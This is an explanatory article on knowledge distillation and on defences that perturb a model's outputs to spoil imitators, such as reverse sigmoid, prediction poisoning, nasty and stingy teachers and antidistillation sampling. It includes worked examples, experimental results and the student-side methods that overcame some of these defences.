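# Altering a model's outputs so that they train imitators poorly: nasty teachers, antidistillation sampling and related defences

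## What is distillation, and what would a defender change in a model's outputs?

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the usual aim is to save money. A company might train a large model at great expense, then distil it into a small one that costs less to run. The method requires only the teacher's outputs, not its weights or training data, so anyone who can send a model questions and keep the answers can attempt it, whether or not the owner agrees. A defender can try to prevent this by altering the outputs so that they still serve the person who asked but train a student poorly. Research on these defences started with image classifiers and now centres on language models.

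Whether such a thing is possible depends on what a student actually picks up from a teacher's outputs, which may be probabilities or text.

### Learning from probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, ordinarily 1. Raising it flattens the distribution: the classes keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink.

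Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities (its soft labels) and not just on the correct class. A picture of a BMW, they observed, has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far likelier than taking it for a carrot. The numbers in a three-class example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) fit the case well:

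| Training target | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Soft label, T = 3 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Suppose one student assigns exactly the teacher's probabilities to this picture, while another has the last two swapped, with 0.01 on the truck and 0.04 on the carrot. Training on the top answer penalises both by the same amount, $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05, so nothing in it would ever correct the second student. Soft labels do tell the two apart. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the student's probabilities $q$ from the teacher's $p$, which is zero when they are equal:

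$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first student scores 0 and the second about 0.04. That is a faint signal, and here the temperature earns its place. Hinton and colleagues raised it for teacher and student alike during training, and multiplied the soft-label part of the loss by $T^2$ because the gradients otherwise shrink by that factor. At $T = 3$ the swapped student's penalty comes to about 0.34, eight times what it was. The whole loss mixes this term with ordinary training on the correct class $y$:

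$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl(-\ln q_y^{(1)}\bigr) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\bigr)$$

The superscripts give the temperature, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. (The 2015 paper has cross-entropy where this formula has KL divergence. The two differ only by a quantity that does not depend on the student, so they train it identically.)

Training on soft labels can improve a student a lot. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. After they raised the student's built-in bias towards 3s by an amount tuned on the test set, it still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had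 learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

Much of what a student learns from a classifier comes from the ratios between small probabilities, which most users never look at. In principle, a defender can change these probabilities without changing the top answer.

### Learning from text

A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so a student with access to those probabilities can match them position by position. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, did this for machine translation and then tried something cruder. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to add up. So they had the teacher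 translate each source sentence once, using a search for a high-probability translation, and trained the student on the result as if a human had written it:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, s;\ \theta_S)$$

Here $s$ is the source sentence, $\hat{y}$ the teacher's translation and $\theta_S$ the student's weights. From English to German, students trained on the teacher's translations did better than students trained to match its probabilities word by word, and from Thai to English they did about as well. This happened even though a single translation carried little of the teacher's total probability, on average 1.3% for German to English.

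The survey *KD4MT* (2026) lists "soft" and "hard" distillation as other names for the two approaches. Hard distillation matters most for today's language models because a copier needs only the text that a provider returns, so hiding the probabilities does not prevent it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical procedure, in which the copier collects prompts, has the teacher respond to them, and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs.

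Text is much better training material when it includes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. A bare answer to a maths problem gives the student only one number to imitate, while a trace also teaches it how to break the problem down, as Libon and colleagues put it. The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which fine-tuned a family of smaller models on outputs of its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from roughly 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared the 32-billion-parameter student with a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The student scored higher on every benchmark. *Scale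 or Reason?* (2025) gives the averages as 71.55 against 58.45, though in a similar comparison by the French company Mistral the gap was under two points.

Researchers are still discussing why traces help so much. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared one of DeepSeek's students with the model it started from, allowing each many attempts per problem. The student solved problems that its starting model did not, which suggests that the traces taught it new ways of reasoning as well as sharpening old ones. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, got a different ranking from DeepSeek's. In almost all the models they trained, reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone on the same questions. But distillation followed by reinforcement learning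 beat either one, so a copier has good reason to want the traces whichever ranking is right.

### Why model owners object

The most obvious reason to defend a model against distillation is money. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method that leading labs routinely apply to their own models. It objects to rivals using distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them.

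The same post accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Similar allegations against DeepSeek had circulated since early 2025 and, as Javaheri and colleagues note, drew rebuttals. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China-based companies. China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

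The other worry is safety. A model declines to help with a biological weapon because its developer trained it to decline, and a student that learns from a million solved coding tasks may never see a refusal. In a February 2026 post, Anthropic said illicit copies were unlikely to keep such safeguards. By October, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it stated as fact that labs had released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Safeguards could plausibly be lost this way, but Anthropic has a commercial stake, and its February post used the same distillation campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, so its account of the problem's severity deserves some caution.

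*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known defence for language models, also argues that the threat of copying gives providers an incentive to hide token probabilities and cut reasoning traces short. A defence that spoiled the traces only for student models would remove some of that incentive, which would benefit users.

### What a defence changes, and how to score it

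Providers have other ways to resist copying. They can withhold material, for instance by returning a short summary instead of the full trace. They can watermark their text with a statistical pattern that helps them recognise a copy afterwards but is not meant to make the student worse. They can also limit queries through rate caps, account checks and terms of service.

Output perturbation, by contrast, returns a usable answer that the defender has altered to reduce its value as training data. For a classifier, the defender alters the probabilities. For a language model, Libon and colleagues list several points at which a defender can intervene. The defender can skew the choice of each token as the model writes, rewrite the reasoning once it is finished, or fine-tune the teacher so that its ordinary output already trains imitators poorly.

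Savani and colleagues set two goals for such a defence. The first, non-distillability, is that a student trained on the altered outputs should do worse on a chosen task than one trained on the teacher's normal outputs. The second, nominal utility, is that the altered outputs should remain probable under the teacher's normal output distribution. Experimenters measure both by test accuracy, running the defence at several strengths and recording the teacher's and student's accuracy at each. The resulting curve is the utility-distillability trade-off. Teacher accuracy is a rough measure of usefulness because it counts only whether the final answer is right, so it can stay high while the text around the answer becomes unpleasant to read.

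The curve means little without another number, the undistilled baseline, which is the accuracy the student reaches with no training on the teacher's outputs. Take some invented figures. A student scores 30% untouched, 60% after training on normal outputs and 45% after training on defended ones. The defence has cut the student's accuracy by a quarter, which sounds respectable. But the copier started at 30% and now has a model at 45%, half of the gain that undefended outputs would have brought:

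$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{45 - 30}{60 - 30} = 0.5$$

The collected outputs would have been worthless only if the student had scored 30%. Pushing the score lower still adds less protection than it may seem to, because a copier who tests the student can discard it and go back to the model they started with, losing only the cost of the queries and the training.

The baseline depends on how researchers choose to prompt the untrained student. Savani and colleagues found that their untrained students scored very low when given no examples, so they put worked examples in the prompt to show the expected form of answer. Without those examples, the baseline would have been lower, and any given student would have seemed to gain more from the teacher.

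A trivial defence is to make the teacher worse. Language models also have a temperature, and raising it makes their choice of tokens more random, which harms the teacher's answers and eventually the student's training. This sacrifices far too much of the teacher's accuracy. On one benchmark, Savani and colleagues had to let it fall to 20% before the student fell below its baseline. A purpose-built defence is worth having only if it harms the student more for the same harm to the teacher.

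That benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In one of them, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet, receives $15 from her parents and twice that from her grandparents, and the model must work out how much more she needs. Research in this area also often uses MATH, which contains harder problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. All three benchmarks are easy for the leading models, but they remain useful here because a student model with a few billion parameters can still do better or worse on them, and because a program can check the answers.

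To choose changes that will harm a student, the defender must estimate their effect without knowing which model the copier will train. Many defences therefore rely on a proxy student, a stand-in model that the defender owns and uses while designing the perturbation. This works only if changes that harm the proxy also harm the real student. Savani and colleagues designed their main experiment to test this. Their teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a smaller Qwen model, and the student trained on the altered traces was a Llama model, from a different family made by Meta.

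## How can a classifier's probabilities be perturbed to mislead an imitator?

The earliest defences of this kind altered the classifier's probabilities before the user received them. Four of them, published between 2018 and 2022, became the standard baselines. They differ in how they choose the alteration and in what they guarantee an honest user, who may want only the top answer or may also rely on the probabilities.

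### Flattening the probabilities

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, added one extra layer to the end of a trained network. They wanted the returned probabilities to give a student the highest possible training loss while the top class stayed where it was. An exact solution would have wiped out the probabilities' meaning, so they settled for an approximation, the reverse sigmoid:

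$$\tilde p_i = c\,\Bigl(p_i - \beta\bigl[s(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_i)) - \tfrac12\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}$ is its inverse. $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ is a constant tuned to the dataset, and $c$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term in square brackets is positive for probabilities above one half and negative for those below, so the layer subtracts from large probabilities and adds to small ones, adding the most to the smallest.

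The picture of a BMW from the previous section had probabilities of 0.95 for BMW, 0.04 for garbage truck and 0.01 for carrot. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the layer changes these to 0.66, 0.16 and 0.18. BMW still has the highest probability, but carrot now ranks above garbage truck. A copier who knows the formula can't simply reverse it, because two different original probabilities can produce the same output.

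On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the copier sent 19,200 queries. A student trained on the undefended teacher's outputs gave the same answer as the teacher on 82% of test images, compared with 40% for a student trained on the defended outputs. On MNIST, the defence reduced agreement from 93% to 68%. The teacher's own accuracy fell only from 75% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 99% on MNIST. However, the formula does not guarantee that the teacher's top answer stays the same, and on CIFAR-10 the defended and undefended teachers gave the same answer on only 85% of images.

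### Turning the student's gradient

A student learns by taking small steps along a gradient, the direction in which changing its weights reduces its loss fastest. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, chose the returned probabilities so that each step would point as far as possible from where it should. Let $G$ be a matrix with one row per class, each row holding the gradient of the student's log-probability for that class with respect to its weights. Clean probabilities $p$ produce the step $G^\top p$, and altered ones produce $G^\top \tilde p$. The defender widens the angle between the two:

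$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde p}{\|G^\top \tilde p\|_2} - \frac{G^\top p}{\|G^\top p\|_2} \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The constraint caps the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities and can never exceed 2. A stricter variant also requires the most probable class to stay the same.

The BMW shows how much a change can do under both constraints. With cross-entropy loss, one training step moves the student's logits in the direction $p - q$, where $q$ is the student's current guess, and the network passes that push back to its weights. Suppose the student already leans towards BMW, and the defender moves 0.40 of the probability from BMW to carrot:

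| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's guess, $q$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $p$ | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Altered probabilities, $\tilde p$ | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Step from clean probabilities, $p - q$ | +0.35 | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| Step from altered probabilities, $\tilde p - q$ | −0.05 | −0.26 | +0.31 |

The top answer is still BMW, but training on the altered probabilities makes the student slightly less confident in BMW and much more likely to predict carrot. The poisoned training step is 83 degrees away from the clean one, so it makes almost no progress in the right direction. The change to the output is large, with an L1 distance of 0.8, and users can see the confidence score drop from 95% to 55%.

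Computing $G$ exactly requires the student's weights, so Orekondy and colleagues used a proxy student, and found that an untrained network with random weights worked best. For each query, they tried putting all the probability on each class in turn, kept the class that gave the widest angle, and blended it into the classifier's true output until they reached the cap. The typical effect was much milder than in the BMW example. On CIFAR-10, at caps just under 1, the gradient turned by about 25 degrees on average even when the defender had the student's actual weights, and a student whose gradient is turned that far still improves, but more slowly.

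The strongest imitator tested had none of the teacher's training data and instead queried it with 50,000 unrelated images, such as handwritten letters for a classifier of digits. On MNIST, the defence cut this imitator's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while lowering the teacher's by less than one point. On CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, the imitator's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's fell by two points. The method was slow because it needed a separate backward pass through the proxy for every class. On a dataset of 256 object types, it increased the time per prediction from 5 milliseconds to about 800.

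### Wrong answers to unfamiliar queries

A copier who sends letters to a digit classifier gives something away, since honest users mostly send digits. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, built a defence on that difference. A classifier tends to be less confident about images unlike those it trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution. When its top probability $p_{\max}$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, their system returns the output $m$ of a second network, which they had trained to be wrong:

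$$\tilde p = (1-a)\,p + a\,m, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1000\,(p_{\max} - \tau)}}$$

The factor of 1000 makes this a switch in all but name. The constraint is a floor on the teacher's accuracy for ordinary inputs, with no limit on how far any single answer may move. (Strictly, this method does touch the classifier. Kariyappa and Qureshi trained theirs on extra, unrelated images to make it less confident about such things.)

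On Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs, the student reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Both defences lowered the teacher's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that the students' scores differ because poisoned probabilities still resemble the original ones, whereas the second network's are unrelated to them. As evidence, they report that when they increased the poisoning until the teacher's accuracy fell to zero, students on MNIST and Flowers-17 still scored close to 50%.

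The defence's weakness is that it assumes the copier has few flower photographs. Someone with a good supply would get mostly true answers. An honest user with an unusual flower might also get a deliberately false answer.

### Steering every step the same way

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, returned to the gradient but replaced the angle with a target. The defender picks a direction $z$ in the space of the student's weights and makes each step go as far along it as the cap permits:

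$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \langle G^\top \tilde p,\ z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde p - p\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

This version has an exact solution. The product $Gz$ assigns each class a value. The defender adds $\epsilon/2$ to the probability of the highest-valued class and subtracts the same total from the lowest-valued classes, starting with the lowest. (The BMW table shows this solution with a cap of 0.8, if carrot has the highest value and BMW the lowest.) The defender can also compute $Gz$ without a separate backward pass for each class, which cut the time per query on the bird dataset from 2.66 seconds to 0.42.

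Mazeika and colleagues used one arbitrary direction for every query, pushing all of the student's weights upwards together. This worked better than aiming for the reverse of the correct gradient, where the push from one picture may cancel the push from the next. They also improved the proxy by training it briefly on the copier's queries, which assumes the defender has the whole batch before answering any of them. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that this training makes the method impractical, since the system that serves predictions would also need the hardware to train a network.

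Mazeika and colleagues tested all four defences against an imitator whose images resembled the teacher's training data. The table gives the imitator's error rate in per cent, first when the defence may raise the teacher's error by up to one percentage point, and then when it may change the probabilities by an average L1 distance of up to 0.5.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, +1 point | CIFAR-10, L1 0.5 | CUB200, +1 point | CUB200, L1 0.5 |
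|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Reverse sigmoid | – | 9.3 | – | 45.9 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4 | 12.1 | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Prediction poisoning | 12.6 | 9.5 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Gradient redirection | 16.4 | 15.5 | 54.1 | 55.6 |

Dashes mark settings where the reverse sigmoid needed L1 distances above 1, which Mazeika and colleagues considered unusable. Gradient redirection does best in every column, though only narrowly on CUB200 at one extra point of error. When the copier had unrelated images instead, adaptive misinformation was clearly better in that CUB200 comparison, with a student error of 64.7% against 57.9%, as one would expect from its design.

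Even in the best of these results, the copier gets a good model. On CIFAR-10 the student began with random weights, so its accuracy before distillation was 10%, the same as guessing. Training on undefended outputs raised its accuracy to 91.0%, and training on defended outputs raised it to 83.6%, about nine-tenths of the undefended gain. Under a tighter cap, an L1 distance of 0.1, gradient redirection raised the student's CIFAR-10 error by half a percentage point.

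To reduce the computation that protection requires, Khaled and colleagues applied the reverse sigmoid's noise only when the teacher's top probability passed a threshold, and used no proxy or second network. They reported answers 37 times faster than the leading alternatives.

### The student that ignores the probabilities

If the top answer is correct, a copier can keep it and discard the other probabilities. Training on "BMW" alone means a target of 1, 0 and 0, so the student in the earlier table takes the step +0.40, −0.30, −0.10. The direction of that step is within half a degree of the one it would have taken from the teacher's clean probabilities. The two are this close because the teacher was already confident, as image classifiers usually are.

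Lee and colleagues anticipated that a copier might ignore the probabilities and train only on the teacher's top answers, or labels, so they tested this. On CIFAR-10, a student trained on the defended teacher's labels matched the teacher on 78% of images, compared with 40% for a student trained on the altered probabilities. More sophisticated countermeasures did much worse. For example, when they trained a network to recover the original probabilities, the resulting student matched the teacher on 22% of images. They argued that pushing copiers to use labels was still useful because students learn more slowly from them. A student needed 19,200 labels to reach the agreement it would have reached with 4,800 sets of unaltered probabilities.

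How much accuracy an imitator loses by training on only the teacher's top answer depends heavily on the number of classes. When Orekondy and colleagues had an undefended teacher return only that answer, the student's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but by 23.4 points on a dataset of 200 bird species. They then trained students on only the top answers of teachers defended by the reverse sigmoid or by the variant of their own method that preserves the top class. On CIFAR-10, these students recovered up to 100% of the accuracy they reached with an undefended teacher.

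This is why Orekondy and colleagues preferred the version without that guarantee. It sometimes returns a wrong top answer, and the label-only student then stayed 9 points below its undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other two methods that can change the top answer, adaptive misinformation and gradient redirection, also held up fairly well. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that labels worked less well than probabilities for a copier with unrelated images. Labels sometimes worked better for a copier who made synthetic images from a few real ones, and in that setting adaptive misinformation only matched prediction poisoning or did slightly better. Against gradient redirection, label-only students had higher error than students trained on the probabilities in most settings, but did better when the perturbation was strong.

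Protection against a label-only student therefore has to come from wrong labels, and honest users receive those too.

### Attempts in 2026

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling from language models to classifiers. The method scores each class by how much learning to predict it would harm a proxy student, then adds that score, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the class's log-probability. Applied directly, it worked badly. The CIFAR-10 teacher's median top probability exceeded 0.99999, which left the defence almost no probability to redistribute among the other classes. At low strength, the defence affected neither model. At a higher strength on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), the teacher lost 12.2 points and the student only 5.9.

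Raising the temperature softens the teacher's overconfident answers, which creates small probabilities to distort. On CIFAR-100, a temperature of 4 with no other perturbation improved the student by 4.7 points. Hinton and colleagues had used the same softening to help students learn. Adding softening to the perturbation harmed the student much more, but it harmed the teacher in proportion. Ullah and Khojasteh also built a selective version that lowered the top logit only where the teacher was overconfident. For the same overall KL divergence from the original probabilities, it harmed the student less than the perturbation without softening, except where the harm was slight anyway.

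What did help was a separate limit for each picture. Let $\text{gap}_j$ be the top class's lead over class $j$ in logits, and $c_j$ the rate at which the perturbation closes that lead as $\lambda$ grows. The defender uses the strength

$$\lambda(x) = \min_{j:\,c_j > 0} \frac{\text{gap}_j - 0.05}{c_j}$$

kept between zero and whatever maximum the defender has chosen. Every answer moves until just before it would flip, so the teacher's top answer provably never changes. The student's accuracy nonetheless fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10.

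The label-only student scored 47.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.6% on CIFAR-10, the same as it would have without the defence. The defence does reverse the incentive to copy from probabilities, as Ullah and Khojasteh say, but a copier who knows about it loses nothing by using only the labels, because these teachers' clean probabilities were no more useful to a student than their labels. When they lifted the limit on a random tenth of inputs, the label-only student dropped to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and the teacher lost 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the student lost about 8 points and the teacher lost 7.9.

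*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the teacher's accuracy only for accounts that the provider already suspects. It adds random noise to the logits, sized to bring the teacher down to a chosen accuracy. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the teacher's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2% and one student's from 59.7% to 49.3%. The student ended up more accurate than the noisy teacher it had learned from because noise partly averages out over thousands of pictures.

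They also tested language models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, treating the four options as classes. The noise lowered a 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 64.2% without distillation, 67.8% after training on clean outputs and 62.9% after training on noisy ones, so copying the noisy outputs made it worse. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, still gained 2.3 points from the noisy outputs.

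The noise changes some of the teacher's top answers, so it also affects students trained only on labels. With a CIFAR-100 teacher's accuracy held at about 47%, such a student reached 44.9% accuracy, compared with 60.5% without the defence. An imitator can counter the noise by querying each image repeatedly and taking the majority answer, and 64 repeats raised the student's accuracy to 56.0%. The provider can make exact repeats useless by fixing the noise for each image, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly altered copy of the image gets fresh noise.

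## How does a "nasty teacher" resist imitation, and did the resistance last?

The defences in the previous section mostly alter a classifier's output probabilities without changing the classifier itself. In *Undistillable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained the network to produce altered probabilities. The resulting network, which they called a nasty teacher, classifies about as well as an ordinary one, but a student that learns from its soft labels performs worse than it would have without a teacher. Once the network is trained, the defence adds no computation to answering a query.

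### Training the distortion in

The defender first trains a classifier in the normal way and freezes it. They then train a second network, usually of the same architecture, with this loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y^{(1)} \;-\; \omega\,\tau_A^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{(\tau_A)}\,\|\,r^{(\tau_A)}\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the new network's probabilities, $r$ is the frozen copy's, $y$ is the correct class, and the superscripts give the temperature. The first term trains the network on the correct class in the ordinary way, which keeps it accurate. The second resembles the soft-label term in Hinton and colleagues' loss with its sign reversed, so training pushes the new network's softened probabilities away from the frozen copy's.

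The weight $\omega$ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up to make the teacher more harmful to imitators. Ma and colleagues used values between 0.004 and 0.01, but these are multiplied by $\tau_A^2$, which is 400 at the temperature of 20 they used for their harder datasets.

The temperature $\tau_A$ sets how soft the probabilities are when the loss compares them. A class that leads another by three logits is about 20 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but only about 1.16 times as likely at 20. The network can therefore do well on both terms of the loss by keeping the correct class slightly ahead and raising a few wrong classes to just behind it.

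Take the BMW picture again, and suppose that a nasty teacher gives it invented logits of 60 for BMW, 57 for carrot and 0 for garbage truck:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal teacher, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Nasty teacher, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Normal teacher, T = 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Nasty teacher, T = 20 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

A user who reads the probabilities at a temperature of 1 would notice little difference between the two networks, since the cross-entropy is about 0.05 for both. The second term, with $\omega = 0.005$, lowers the nasty teacher's loss by 0.58.

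The student in the earlier gradient example guessed 0.60 for BMW, 0.30 for truck and 0.10 for carrot. At a temperature of 20, a training step towards the normal teacher's soft labels lowers the student's score for carrot, while a step towards the nasty teacher's labels raises it three-quarters as much as it raises the score for BMW. The student also has little room for error when copying the nasty teacher, whose scores span 60 logits. A mistake of a twentieth of that range is enough to put carrot first. The normal teacher's scores span only 4.6 logits, and BMW leads by 3.2 logits.

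Real nasty teachers produced the same pattern. Ma and colleagues plotted their softened outputs on CIFAR-10 and found several peaks where the normal network had one. For example, "bird" and "dog" both scored high on one picture. Ma and colleagues hypothesised that these peaks mislead the student.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, the student trained on the teacher's own training images, using a mixture of nine parts soft labels to one part correct labels. The undistilled baseline is the same student trained on the correct labels alone. The table shows selected results as percentage accuracy. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are compact networks.

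| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, normal → nasty | Student | No teacher | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1 → 94.6 | Five-layer network | 86.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1 → 94.6 | ResNet-18 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.1 → 77.1 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78.1 → 77.1 | MobileNetV2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 3.4 |
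| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.0 → 60.1 | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.7 | 58.0 | 41.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.0 → 60.1 | ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 48.2 |

Across all the experiments, the teacher lost between 0.02 and 2.6 points of accuracy, and every student of a nasty teacher finished below its baseline. The largest drops, of 50 to 68 points, were all in MobileNetV2, which failed to train. The other students dropped by under 2 to about 12 points on the two CIFAR datasets, and by up to 33 on Tiny-ImageNet.

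The effect held when the student was larger than the teacher, when the student had only a tenth of the training images, and at every student temperature from 1 to 20. Higher temperatures generally made the student worse. Giving the soft labels less weight helped the student, but the student then learned less from the teacher.

These copiers had little to gain from any teacher, because they already owned the labelled training set and could train a good classifier without one. A normal teacher added at most about four points. The defence was less effective against a copier who had no images and so depended on the teacher. Ma and colleagues tested this case with a method called DAFL, which generates synthetic pictures to which the teacher responds strongly. The nasty teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 92.5% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1% to 65.7% on CIFAR-100. Since this copier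 could only have guessed without the teacher, they still kept about 92% of the gain that an undefended teacher would have given them.

### Keeping only the largest scores

A few false peaks do a lot of harm to imitators even though the correct class still comes first. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) attribute this to sparsity, meaning that a handful of classes take nearly all of the softened probability. They used that idea to build a "stingy teacher", which needs no retraining. The defender takes an ordinary network's logits, keeps the few largest and sets the rest to minus infinity, which gives the remaining classes a probability of zero.

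If the defender keeps only two classes for the BMW picture, the softened probabilities at a temperature of 20 are 0.54 for BMW, 0.46 for garbage truck and zero for carrot. These look much like the nasty teacher's row in the table above, but they don't imply a false resemblance, since a BMW is more like a truck than a carrot. A student that swaps the probabilities of the two vehicles incurs a KL penalty of only 0.013. If it instead leaves carrot at the normal teacher's 0.30, the penalty is 0.36, nearly thirty times as large. Training therefore mostly pushes the probabilities of the excluded classes towards zero, and the student learns little about which of the remaining classes is right.

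In *Adversarial Sparse Teacher*, Yilmaz and Keles (2024) compared nasty and stingy teachers on the same networks. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, the student reached 78.3% accuracy with no teacher, 74.7% with a nasty teacher and 55.3% with a stingy one. The stingy teacher's own accuracy does not change, because it always keeps its top class.

Their own defence gives more evidence that sparsity matters. They trained a network to respond to an ordinary picture with a sparse version of its output for a deliberately corrupted one, which lowered the student's accuracy to 65.9%. Without the sparsity, the student reached 79.7%, better than with no teacher. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because when they trained a network to imitate the sparse outputs for ordinary pictures, the same student's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

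A milder form of the problem arises even when language-model researchers are trying to help student models learn. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) proved that storing only a teacher's top probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the full distribution, and that the student performs worse as a result.

### Students that learned anyway

The first response came within the year, when *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation*, by Kundu, Sun and colleagues, introduced a "skeptical" student, in which the teacher's soft labels directly influence only part of the network. On CIFAR-100, a skeptical MobileNetV2 trained with a nasty teacher reached 66.6%, compared with 7.1% for an ordinary one. The skeptical student avoided most of the harm but gained nothing from the teacher, since the same network scored 69.2% without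 one. A skeptical ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet did gain, scoring 65.8% against a baseline of 63.1%.

They also found that the damage can pass to later students. When an ordinary student of a nasty teacher was used as a teacher, the next student ended up 6.6 points below its baseline. A skeptical student used the same way did not pass on the damage.

In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) identified two weaknesses in the nasty teacher's outputs. First, the false peaks overshadow the differences among the low-scoring classes but don't erase them, so a student that is less dominated by the peaks can still learn from those differences. Second, the true similarities between classes are hidden but recoverable. Jandial and colleagues reconstructed an approximation of the original teacher's outputs, and on CIFAR-100 its KL divergence from the original was 5.8, compared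 with 14.6 for the nasty teacher.

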